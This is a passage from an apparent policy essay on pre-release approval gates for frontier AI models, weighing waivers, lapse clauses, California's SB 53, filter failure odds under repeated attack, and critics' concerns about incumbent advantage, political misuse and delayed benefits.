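A waiver might still be justified. If the rival's filters are so weak that attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model, six days of delay would protect few people. The board could grant the waiver openly, and 30 days later the company would have to meet the threshold or restrict the model to vetted users. But a published waiver gives the next company a precedent, as one surgical mesh did for another. The board should therefore have to estimate the total risk with all such models on sale, not just the risk that the new model adds.

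The lapse clause would come under the most pressure, because after six months customers will have built products on the model and the company will probably be busy testing its successor. The rule needs to end public access by default at that point unless the company has completed a new round of tests.

California's SB 53 does not delay amendments to a company's published framework, but it could give some legal force to a company's own 60-day delay if the framework included one. A court might not enforce that delay.

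Even if everyone obeyed the rule, it would leave gaps. An attacker who could try 700 times would have an even chance of getting through filters that fail once in 1,000 attempts, so the company would also need to close accounts that keep trying. The rule also covers only one known danger, and it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before release.

### The case against release gates

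Critics argue that gates protect the largest companies. A large developer can afford 3,000 attacks, an auditor and a team to deal with regulators, while a startup may not be able to. The AI Now Institute, which favors more regulation, accepts that startups may be more reluctant to share information about unfinished products. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when a few firms dominate an industry. If so, the system would become easier to run as it drove out small companies, and officials would have little reason to notice the harm. SB 53 exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties, but a small company can still modify a powerful open model.

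Political misuse is a second danger. A model produces speech, so a government that can block its release can also punish the company for that speech. Londoño raises this danger and wants Congress to set legal limits on officials' power over models. The rule described above avoids part of the problem because the company's own board decides, but the board may give in to pressure from the rival's launch.

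Gates also delay benefits. Defenders who could use a new model to find flaws in hospital software must wait along with everyone else, and, as with the drug lag, nobody can name the people an earlier release would have helped. A ten-day test causes little harm through delay. A process that begins before training, like the one in *Certified Safe*, could cause much more if officials were slow, and a company could not avoid the delay by hiring more testers. The risk of delay is a good reason to apply gates only to models that may be able to cause severe harm.

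Governments could start with lighter rules and learn from them. The 1906 drug law gave officials no power to block a new drug, and the FDA's present system took decades to develop. In an earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggests that rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would help governments experiment. Reversibility would also make the rules easier to drop under pressure. A more serious problem with learning gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms might come first and be hard to recover from.
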